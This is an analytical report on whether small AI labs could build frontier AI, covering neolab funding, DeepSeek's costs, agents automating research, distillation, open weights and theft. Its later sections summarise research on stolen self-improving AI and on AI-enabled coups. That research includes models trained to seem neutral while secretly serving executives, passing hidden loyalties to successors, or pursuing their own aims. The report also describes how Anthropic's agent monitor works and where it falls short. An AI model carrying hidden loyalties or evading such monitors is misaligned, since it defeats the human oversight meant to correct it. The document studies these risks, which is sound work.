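Investors could accept FutureSearch's dates and still fund neolabs. Radical Ventures says that most neolabs will not reach the frontier, but that one that does could pay for all the rest. At SSI's last reported valuation of $32 billion, an investor would roughly break even on average if the company had a 3% chance of becoming worth $1 trillion and otherwise became worthless (ignoring the wait and dilution from later share issues). The $23 billion therefore shows that investors consider success possible, but not that they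 consider it likely.

The forecasts also rest partly on the premise, which Byrnes rejects, that building the most capable AI takes a lot of compute, money and senior hires. FutureSearch counts a neolab's deficit in each as a reason for a late date. If the next paradigm needs very little of any of them, a company with no visible results could take the lead within months. FutureSearch concedes something similar about AMI Labs, whose success would barely show up on a leaderboard for language models. A better forecast for these companies would separately estimate the chance that the missing idea exists and the chance that a given team finds it.

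### Companies betting on automated research

Recursive Superintelligence and Discovery Loop hope to have AI do much of the work that a frontier developer employs thousands of people to do. Recursive Superintelligence, Richard Socher's company, has hundreds of millions of dollars in funding, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The company's founders take evolution as their model and want a system that keeps making discoveries and optimising itself without a fixed end point, according to The Next Web (2026).

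On 5 August 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, announced the company Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who also came from Google. The four had worked together for 14 to 30 years. Jacobs and Dean describe the company's mission as automating "machine learning, science, and engineering". The loop in the name is the cycle of proposing a hypothesis, running an experiment, judging the result and learning from it. The company intends to use its system on its own research before it sells anything.

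CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that Dean's company closed its first funding round on 2 December. Google's parent company, Alphabet, was among the investors. The team had grown to 43 people and had run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents worked to improve its models and infrastructure. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) adds that the staff spent their first days building their own version-control system, distributed file system, job scheduler and programming tool. Few teams of that size could do this in a few weeks, but the founders had already designed much of the equivalent software at Google.

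Dean also says that each member of the team is at least ten times as productive as people at other organisations he knows, by several measures that he has not published. If the claim is true and carries over to research, 43 people could do the work of 430, which is still less than a tenth of Anthropic's headcount. The number of loops is also hard to interpret, because a loop that speeds up a file system by 1% counts the same as one that finds a better way to train models. A program can run thousands of the first kind without producing any of the second.

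FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to be mainly a customer of the frontier developers, whose models would run its loops. A small group would then be doing work that once took a large one, but only for as long as a large company sold it access. This would support a weak form of the claim that a small group could build highly capable AI, because the group's most important tool would be someone else's model. If Discovery Loop uses its $1.2 billion to train strong models of its own, it will support a version of the claim in which the group is much more independent. Four months after its launch, it had not announced a product or a release date.

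### Thinking Machines and Reflection AI

Two neolabs have released models that outsiders can rank, and both are well behind the leaders. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025. By July it had raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, and nearly two-thirds of its team had worked at OpenAI, according to BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia and Jane Street back Mira Murati’s AI start-up* (2025). The company therefore started with a lot of tacit knowledge about building frontier models.

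Thinking Machines has struggled to keep its experienced researchers. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, went to Meta in October 2025. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI, and Lilian Weng followed that summer. After the January departures, Fortune (2026) suggested that new AI labs also had trouble getting chips and often lacked a clear business plan. By then Thinking Machines had released one product, Tinker, which lets researchers adapt existing open models.

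Soon afterwards, Thinking Machines reached a deal that could solve its chip problem. Nvidia agreed to deploy at least a gigawatt of its systems for the company and made what it called a significant investment in it. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and Nvidia's chief executive estimates that an AI data centre of that size costs $50 billion or more. Thinking Machines would need at least 25 times the money it raised in 2025 to buy one outright, so it will have to rent or borrow. Radical Ventures thinks neolabs now find it harder to secure several years of guaranteed access to compute than to raise capital.

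Thinking Machines later released its own model, Inkling. It debuted in thirteenth place out of roughly a hundred on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmark results into one score. Reflection AI's first open-weight model, Beam 1.0, came out on 16 October 2026 and scored 30 on the index, when fifth place required 54. (Inkling would score about 25 on the same scale.)

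These results support a limited version of the claim that a small group could build highly capable AI. Companies less than three years old, with a few billion dollars and former employees of the leading developers, can build a respectable model. But these two have not built a frontier model, and neither is clearly a small group. Reflection AI grew from roughly 60 people to about 230 in a year, and its model scored only a little over half of what fifth place required. Both companies' models are first attempts, and Thinking Machines does not yet have most of its planned compute, so a fairer comparison will be possible in 2028.

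### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company with far fewer famous researchers, had already come much closer. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou, China, in 2023 and funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition math problems, DeepSeek reported a score of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1's weights.

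Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote five DeepSeek papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had experience at American institutions, but most of them had returned to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his staff included no "mysterious geniuses". He mostly hired recent graduates of leading Chinese universities, doctoral students close to finishing, and people a few years into their careers.

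The recruiter estimated that only 1,000 to 2,000 people in the world can develop and deploy a large model. Few of DeepSeek's researchers could have been among them in 2023. The team learned by building a series of models over about a year and a half, with steady funding and their own chips. So a shortage of experienced people slows a new group down but does not necessarily stop it. DeepSeek is also evidence against the view that a project needs star researchers, though Liang may have been unusually good at spotting talent before others did.

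DeepSeek's team was small compared with those at OpenAI or Google, but it had far more than fifty people. The report on V3, the model on which R1 builds, lists roughly 200 contributors, including people who labelled data and handled legal compliance. The R1 paper lists a similar number but names only 18 as core contributors. Those 18 could do the decisive work on R1 because about ten times as many people had helped to build V3 and its training systems.

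The cost of V3 became famous for the wrong reason. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. The company's calculation is simple:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour = $5.576 million

The $2 is an assumed rental price. The report states that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the hardware. The extra training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000, according to DeepSeek's September 2025 paper in *Nature*.

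High-Flyer had built a cluster of about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the export controls began. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers had cost about $1.6 billion. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and some of the chips would have served customers or the hedge fund. If the estimate is roughly right, the hardware cost nearly 300 times as much as the famous training run, and all the chips working together could have repeated that run in less than two and a half days.

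A group with $6 million therefore could not have done what DeepSeek did. It could have paid for the final training run, but only if it already had the finished design, cleaned data and working software, which DeepSeek developed through earlier experiments. Two years later, any group can get most of the result for free by downloading V3 and R1. This is much stronger evidence for the copying claim than for the claim that a small group could build such a system from its own resources.

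DeepSeek had copied a good deal from other companies. It used Google's transformer and a design called mixture of experts, which Google researchers had shown to work at scale in 2017. Such a model has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for each word, which saves compute. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion at a time. The company's first language models closely followed the published structure of Meta's Llama. OpenAI had hidden the details of o1, but its results showed that training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers was worth the effort.

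OpenAI also said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. The DeepSeek researchers who published in *Nature* replied that they had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages they collected contained some. Outsiders can't determine how much those outputs helped.

Still, DeepSeek added ideas of its own. It reduced the working memory a model needs while writing an answer, split the experts into smaller and more specialised parts, and trained a very large model with less precise arithmetic than others had been willing to use. Its engineers also wrote low-level code to get around the H800's slow connections. It then published most of this work. These were refinements within the existing paradigm, and many people in Hanson's community of tool builders might have made them. They show that a team outside the leading companies can find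 valuable improvements, but that isn't enough to support the finding claim if highly capable AI still requires a new paradigm.

### Why the record is hard to read

Failed neolabs rarely announce that they have failed. According to Radical Ventures, the ordinary outcome is a sale to a larger company that wants the staff. In a worse one, the money runs out and the researchers leave for employers offering ten times the pay. A buyer may call the purchase a partnership, and the founders go on to senior jobs. Inflection AI, which a co-founder of DeepMind started in 2022, raised more than $1.5 billion and reported in March 2024 that its newest model nearly matched GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its roughly 70 staff. Inflection would not appear in a count of surviving companies, and it might be missing from a count of failures as well.

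Such sales also make it harder to learn how much small companies can achieve. Inflection had shown that fewer than a hundred people could build a model nearly as good as the previous year's best, but its employees moved to Microsoft before finding out whether they could afford to do it again. Any neolab that makes good progress becomes more attractive to buyers, and Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in 2025. Small groups may therefore look less successful than they are, because the best of them stop being independent.

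Outsiders also choose which small groups to count after seeing the results. Anthropic and DeepSeek are often discussed because they succeeded, while few people remember the dozens of startups with similar plans that achieved little. The Economist's 29 neolabs are a better sample, since most have yet to succeed or fail. Most are also less than two years old, and OpenAI took five years to get from its founding to GPT-3, so it is too early to count their lack of frontier models heavily against them.

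Secrecy hides some successes for a time. A small group with a decisive idea would have good reason to keep it secret, because larger companies could copy it and use it with far more compute. Reporters would have to look for indirect signs, such as large chip orders, well-informed investors or researchers who stop publishing. SSI shows all of these. A group that needed only ten H100s would not need Nvidia's help and might give outsiders no sign.

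## Whether AI systems can replace most of the research staff

DeepSeek credited roughly 200 people with V3. AI agents, language models that can run code and use other software to work through a long task, can now do some of that work. If agents write the code for experiments, run it and read the results, while researchers think of the experiments and decide what to try next, 50 people might be able to run a project that used to need several hundred. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

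Replacing staff with AI agents would raise the compute bill, because every agent is a model running on chips. According to Rai's report on Anthropic, the value of the company's internal use of Claude already exceeds its monthly employee costs. Staff also cost less than compute. Even if each of Anthropic's employees cost $1 million a year, their pay for the first half of 2026 would have been less than a third of its bill for computing and infrastructure. Replacing all of them with agents that cost nothing would save less than a quarter of the combined total, so even a very small group could still face most of the expense.

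### One engineer and 64 agents

In May 2026 a single engineer used AI agents to rewrite Bun, a program of 535,496 lines, in 11 days, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Bun, which he created, runs JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It was written in Zig, a programming language that leaves programmers to manage memory by hand, and memory mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust, the new language, catches many such mistakes before a program runs.

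Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the code from one language to the other, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner ran about 50 of these automated workflows, with up to 64 agents at a time, and when something went wrong he usually changed the workflow instead of correcting the code himself.

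According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents produced the translation in about two days, but none of it worked at first. They then spent about 12 hours fixing about 1,600 compilation errors, and several more days getting the code to pass Bun's existing tests. Sumner later found 19 new faults, all since fixed. He estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. If he is right, the agents reduced the labour about a hundredfold.

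Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a model the company had not yet released. The task also suited agents unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could detect the agents' mistakes. Researchers looking for a better way to train a model have no finished version to copy. Sumner adds that his team would never have done the rewrite by hand, so the agents didn't replace three engineers.

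### What AI companies say about their own research

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude now does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that its index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where Claude does at least large parts of a task under close direction, and none was at AL5.

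The ratings come from Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index also doesn't translate directly into jobs. If supervising a task takes a tenth of the time that doing it would, moving 26% of the work to Claude would free about 23% of the staff's time, which is useful but far from enough to replace most of them. Anthropic has grown more than fivefold while its use of agents has risen, though many of the new employees don't do research.

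Anthropic's staff report larger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. But METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. That earlier stage may matter more for a small group, since the group would still have people to do what the agents can't.

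OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to step in.

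Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. For example, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These figures depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

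In another experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured success as the share of the performance gap closed between training with weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

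Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated the first copy's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases where the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the first copy's suggestion higher only about 20% of the time. Agents might therefore help a mediocre researcher avoid some mistakes but do little to improve a very good researcher's decisions.

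### When the original authors graded the work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to improve. The agents received the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model trained on tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run Claude Opus 4.8, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

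Both agents' papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing broken software and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions on this point had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents lacked judgement. They began with ideas similar to the authors' own, then gave them up after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

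More money would not have helped, since both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent. They also received plenty of criticism from other AI agents, which reviewed the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. The two agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to a more lenient outside reviewing tool.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could improve AI systems by using AI reviewers' verdicts as a reward in training, if those reviewers can reliably recognise good research. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers could tell good research from bad or would have rejected any paper.

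Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, so the result is less likely to be due to one model or the software around it. The larger uncertainty is whether building better AI requires this kind of research. Anthropic argues that it mostly doesn't, because ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much frontier development is of this kind.

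If Anthropic is right, agents can already do much of the work of improving language models. They are less likely to find the missing algorithm that Byrnes expects, because finding it requires recognising a promising idea before it improves any test result. A small group pursuing a new paradigm would still need people with good research taste, but perhaps very few others. Neither experiment tested having an excellent researcher make the decisions and hundreds of agents carry them out. Epoch AI expects this arrangement to make the best researchers even more valuable, particularly those who have managed research.

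### Faster coding with slow experiments

Suppose a project spends ten months on coding and ten months waiting for experiments, none of which can overlap. If agents make coding ten times faster, it takes one month, and the project takes 11 months instead of 20. That makes it only 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would make it only twice as fast. In general:

speedup = 1 ÷ (share of time spent on experiments + share spent on coding ÷ 10)

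| Share of time spent on coding | Speedup if coding is 10 times faster | Speedup if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

The parts of a process that are not sped up limit how much faster the whole can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into this limit. People there now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and employees come up with far more projects than the company can pursue.

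AI can reduce the staff a project needs by much more than it reduces the time. Suppose the same project employs 100 people, of whom 80 write code and 20 plan and interpret experiments. The company could keep everyone and finish in 11 months, or keep only eight of the coders, let coding take ten months as before, and finish in 20 months with 28 people. A group of 28 people can therefore attempt what used to require 100, as long as it can pay for the same experiments and the chips to run them.

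A small group's larger competitors have the same agents. If each person can do the work of 100, a group of fifty matches the labour of a company of 5,000, about the size of Anthropic today. But Anthropic could then do the work of more than half a million people. Agents therefore do more to help a small group reach a given level of capability than to help it get there first, unless the large company gains little from the extra agents.

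### How many agents can usefully work at once

Adding AI researchers to a project might achieve little. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two research teams that discover the same thing achieve no more than one team. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools and methods for this "parallelization technology" and argues that, at any given moment, it limits how many researchers a project can use.

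Some experiments also have to run in order because each depends on the result of the one before. More chips let a company run more of these sequences at once but don't shorten any of them. A million agents would also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Sumner ran into a small version of this coordination problem when his agents began undoing one another's changes within two minutes. He banned the commands responsible and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code.

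Today's agents also tend to approach problems in the same way, because they are copies of the same model. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Bohr together. A small group that depends on one model inherits its blind spots and has few people to notice them.

Trammell also sees factors that work in the opposite direction. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, need no training period and can share their records instantly, so switching from people to agents might greatly increase the number that can work together. Developers might also learn to make agents whose thinking varies more than people's does, and agents presumably won't leave to start a rival company.

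Trammell distinguishes three possible outcomes once AI has automated research. If the ability to coordinate agents improves as fast as their effective number grows, progress accelerates as standard economic models predict. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than AI itself, progress accelerates less. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. Almost nobody has measured which outcome is most likely. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

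Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August 2026. If the benefit of adding agents flattens out at 1,000, a small group that can pay for 1,000 loses little by having no more. If it doesn't flatten out, a large company can use its compute to run a research staff that no small group can match. In either case, the large company keeps its advantage in experiments.

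### A research staff that can be copied

Anyone who copies an AI model that can do research can run as many copies as their chips allow, while a human researcher who changes jobs can help only one new employer at a time. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems without assembling a talented workforce. A group that could not recruit frontier researchers because of its reputation or aims would then no longer need to recruit them.

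The chips would remain an obstacle. Sumner's port cost about $165,000 for at most 64 agents over 11 days, or at least $234 per agent per day. At that rate, running 1,000 agents for a year would cost around $85 million, not counting experiments. Someone with stolen weights might spend much less, because they would pay for chips instead of paying Anthropic's prices. But they would lack the company's data, experimental records and training software unless they had stolen those too.

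Clymer and colleagues describe a threshold beyond which copying becomes especially dangerous. An AI would cross it if, with help from no more than "a handful of people with generic technical skills", it could quickly improve itself or other systems, for example within a year, until they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. A group with such an AI would need neither a large staff nor exceptional researchers to reach that level of capability.

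However, the definition counts as "little" any amount of compute under 100 times what frontier developers use for training. A current frontier run costs about $500 million, so "little" compute could cost up to $50 billion, and an AI could cross the threshold while still being far too expensive for a small group to improve. The paper calls its accounts of rapid self-improvement speculative and says the threshold may never be crossed. It recommends that developers put strong security in place beforehand, because stolen software that can improve itself keeps getting more dangerous after the theft. Such security would take years to prepare, so developers have a reason to begin before they know how likely the scenario is.

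Clymer and colleagues accept that wider access could also help people defend themselves and keep power from concentrating. If only one company has AI researchers it can copy, its leaders gain an enormous advantage over everyone else.

### Seizing power with an AI workforce

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, then reinstated him because nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If AI agents could have done most of their work, the threat would have been much weaker. Employees can also refuse a particular task, warn the public or talk a colleague out of a bad decision. A company that replaces them loses these checks, even if it only wanted to save money, and a government or criminal can more easily bribe or coerce the few people who remain.

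In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought extend this reasoning to seizing control of a country. They argue that this has so far required the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. Advanced AI could do those people's work. The most likely plotters already hold high positions, such as the head of a leading AI company or of a government, so their small group would start with resources that a small independent team would not have.

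The paper describes three ways AI could make such a coup possible. First, a leader could replace staff or soldiers with AI systems that openly obey that leader. Second, a company's executives could train models to appear neutral while secretly serving the executives, and governments and armies might then adopt those models. If the models also did AI research, they could pass the same loyalty on to their successors. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks and designing weapons. Automated research makes the third more likely, because the first company to automate its research might gain a large lead.

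The plotters would have to control their AI. An AI able to overthrow a government might pursue aims of its own, in which case the plotters would soon lose whatever power they had gained. This would not make everyone else safer, because the plotters would already have removed the people who could have stopped either them or the AI.

A company that could run without employees would also still be far from able to run a country without soldiers. Governments control police forces and armies, and they can cut off a data centre's electricity. Rival companies would have advanced AI too, unless one company had gained a large and lasting lead. If Trammell's limits on parallel research are tight, such a lead would take longer to build and others would have more time to react. The argument is stronger for a head of government who already commands the army and needs AI mainly to replace those who would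 disobey than for a company executive, who would have to rely on secret loyalties or a very large technical lead.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, have independent experts check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several institutions. Sharing access gives more people the chance to misuse or leak a model, but restricting it to protect against theft leaves more power with those who already have it. One compromise is to give several trusted institutions access while keeping the weights secure, though this depends on those institutions remaining independent of one another.

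Companies could also use AI to watch for abuses. Anthropic says an automated monitor on its main platform checks every action its research agents take before the action is carried out. In August 2026, this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Such monitoring can catch an agent that misbehaves or an employee who misuses one, but it offers little protection against executives who can change what the monitors look for.

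## How the know-how spreads from one group to another

A small group that replaces most of its staff with AI agents still has to learn how to build a frontier model, and frontier developers now publish little of what they know. The group can look for this knowledge in papers, new recruits, gossip, a competitor's chatbot, downloaded models or stolen files, but these sources provide very different things. When OpenAI announced o1, for example, its competitors learned that such a model was possible but not how to build one. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets a finished system to use but may have no idea how to build another.

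Just knowing that something works can save a lot of time. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran after Roger Bannister showed it was possible. An AI company that knows a solution exists will keep looking after its first attempts fail, and its managers will be more willing to pay for the search.

### Rebuilding from published information

The clearest example is AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind program that in late 2020 easily won CASP14, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. DeepMind at first described it only in outline. Outsiders knew that it compared each protein with related ones, used the attention mechanism found in transformers, and was trained as a single system to predict a protein's shape from its sequence. They did not know its exact design, how the training program scored errors, or which training tricks had mattered.

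Minkyung Baek and colleagues, mostly in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, used these clues to build a similar program called RoseTTAFold. Epoch AI reports that they came close to AlphaFold 2 within seven months. On a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Baek's team trained it for four weeks on 64 of Nvidia's V100 chips, which would cost about $86,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Their paper has about 30 authors, but many of them supplied experimental data or tested the predictions, so fewer built the program itself.

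DeepMind published its full method and all its code except the training code on the day the RoseTTAFold paper came out. Another academic-led team, Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, later wrote their own training code and matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy with a program called OpenFold. An outline of the method had therefore been enough to get close to that accuracy, and the full paper helped others match it.

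This was easier than copying a frontier language model because Baker's laboratory had worked on protein structure for more than two decades, so its members already had much of the tacit knowledge they needed. The training run was also small. Epoch AI estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a thirty-thousandth of a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP.

Larger companies have copied language-model breakthroughs just as quickly. Several released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true delay longer. This fast copying shows that a breakthrough is hard to keep exclusive, but the companies that did it had large staffs and plenty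 of chips, so it doesn't show that fifty people could have done the same.

Even if a competitor fully understood a new method on the day of its release, it might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would use those months to improve its own model.

### Changing jobs and talking

An engineer who changes employer brings tacit knowledge and can share details that papers leave out, such as which promising ideas failed at full scale. Companies rarely publish such failures, although knowing about them could save a small group much of its compute budget. The engineer leaves behind the code, the experimental records, the chips and the colleagues who understood other parts of the system. The engineer's knowledge also goes out of date as methods change.

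Know-how moves in both directions between rich and poor organisations. Researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a much smaller French developer, while many others have left universities for companies with more compute. A small group can learn a great deal by hiring one experienced person, but a frontier developer can hire that person back with higher pay. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living.

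Researchers also talk to friends at other companies. A remark over dinner is unlikely to include enough detail to reproduce a method, but the listener may learn which of five ideas to try first. The remark may also be wrong, and the listener can't check it without running an experiment. Because these conversations depend on knowing people, they probably help companies in the San Francisco Bay Area most, where several of the largest developers are based.

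According to one economic estimate cited by Epoch AI, a company's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%. The estimate measures financial gains across many industries, not AI capability, but it suggests that companies benefit from one another's research and still need to do their own.

### Training on another model's answers

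A developer that uses distillation copies some of a stronger model's abilities without learning how that model's owner produced them. The stronger model's answers show what a good solution looks like but don't include the training data, the training software or the experiments that failed, so the developer may be unable to go any further once it loses access to that model.

DeepSeek's distillation experiments show how much of R1's ability a smaller model can retain. The company used material from R1 to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The table gives the scores on competition mathematics (AIME and MATH) and hard science questions (GPQA). "Active weights" are those the model uses for each piece of text.

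| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student model, with 7 billion weights, keeps nearly all of the teacher's score on MATH but loses almost a third of it on GPQA. Testing only on MATH would suggest that distillation had copied the teacher almost completely. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student one-hundredth the size of its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

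Collecting enough answers is not difficult. R1's student models learned from about 800,000 examples, or around 4 billion tokens (the words and parts of words that a model processes). Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's answers, and alleges that MiniMax alone had more than 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as much text as R1's student models used.

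The White House has also accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Such accusations are hard to check from outside. Analysts can look for words and phrases typical of one model in the output of another, but a match doesn't prove distillation, because the web is now full of AI-written text that any developer might have collected by accident. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic's own models learned from DeepSeek's.

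Answers alone are also a poor way to teach a model to reason in many settings. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that such reasoning usually requires large-scale training by trial and error, which the student model's developer has to learn to do for itself.

### Released weights

An open-weight model gives its users the finished system. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights, at one byte each, take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least nine chips unless the user compresses the model. A group that could never have paid for DeepSeek's research can use the result, train it further and remove its safeguards. Pilz and colleagues stress that the developer can't reverse the release.

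A model's weights contain little information about how to make a better model. A user can examine the network's structure and test how it behaves, but usually can't recover the training data or tell which of the developer's choices mattered. Many developers publish some of this information in a separate report, as DeepSeek did, so people sometimes credit the weights with spreading know-how that came from the report.

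In 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. The lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score to when an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI finds that the lag has stayed fairly constant, even though the gap in training compute has grown.

Four months is a reasonable estimate of how long a group must wait to download something similar to today's best public model. It is a poor estimate of how quickly know-how spreads:

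- The companies that release these models are mostly large Chinese developers with far more people and chips than a small group.
- Some of them may have caught up partly by distillation, which copies abilities without the method.
- Developers can tune a model to do well on familiar benchmarks, so the lag on real work may be longer.
- A closed model may have existed for months inside a company before its release, which would also make the true lag longer.

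The lag also depends on decisions by a few companies. Alibaba releases most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since 2024. Meta championed open models that year and later began to move away from them. Baidu became more open, releasing the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success. If the few companies near the frontier all stopped releasing weights, the measured lag could grow from months to years even though no one had lost any know-how.

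### Theft

Depending on what a thief can reach, they may get information about a company's designs or a finished model. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. The hacker took details of the company's designs from these discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. In March 2023, about a week after Meta started giving approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, somebody leaked the weights online, and anyone who downloaded them had the finished model.

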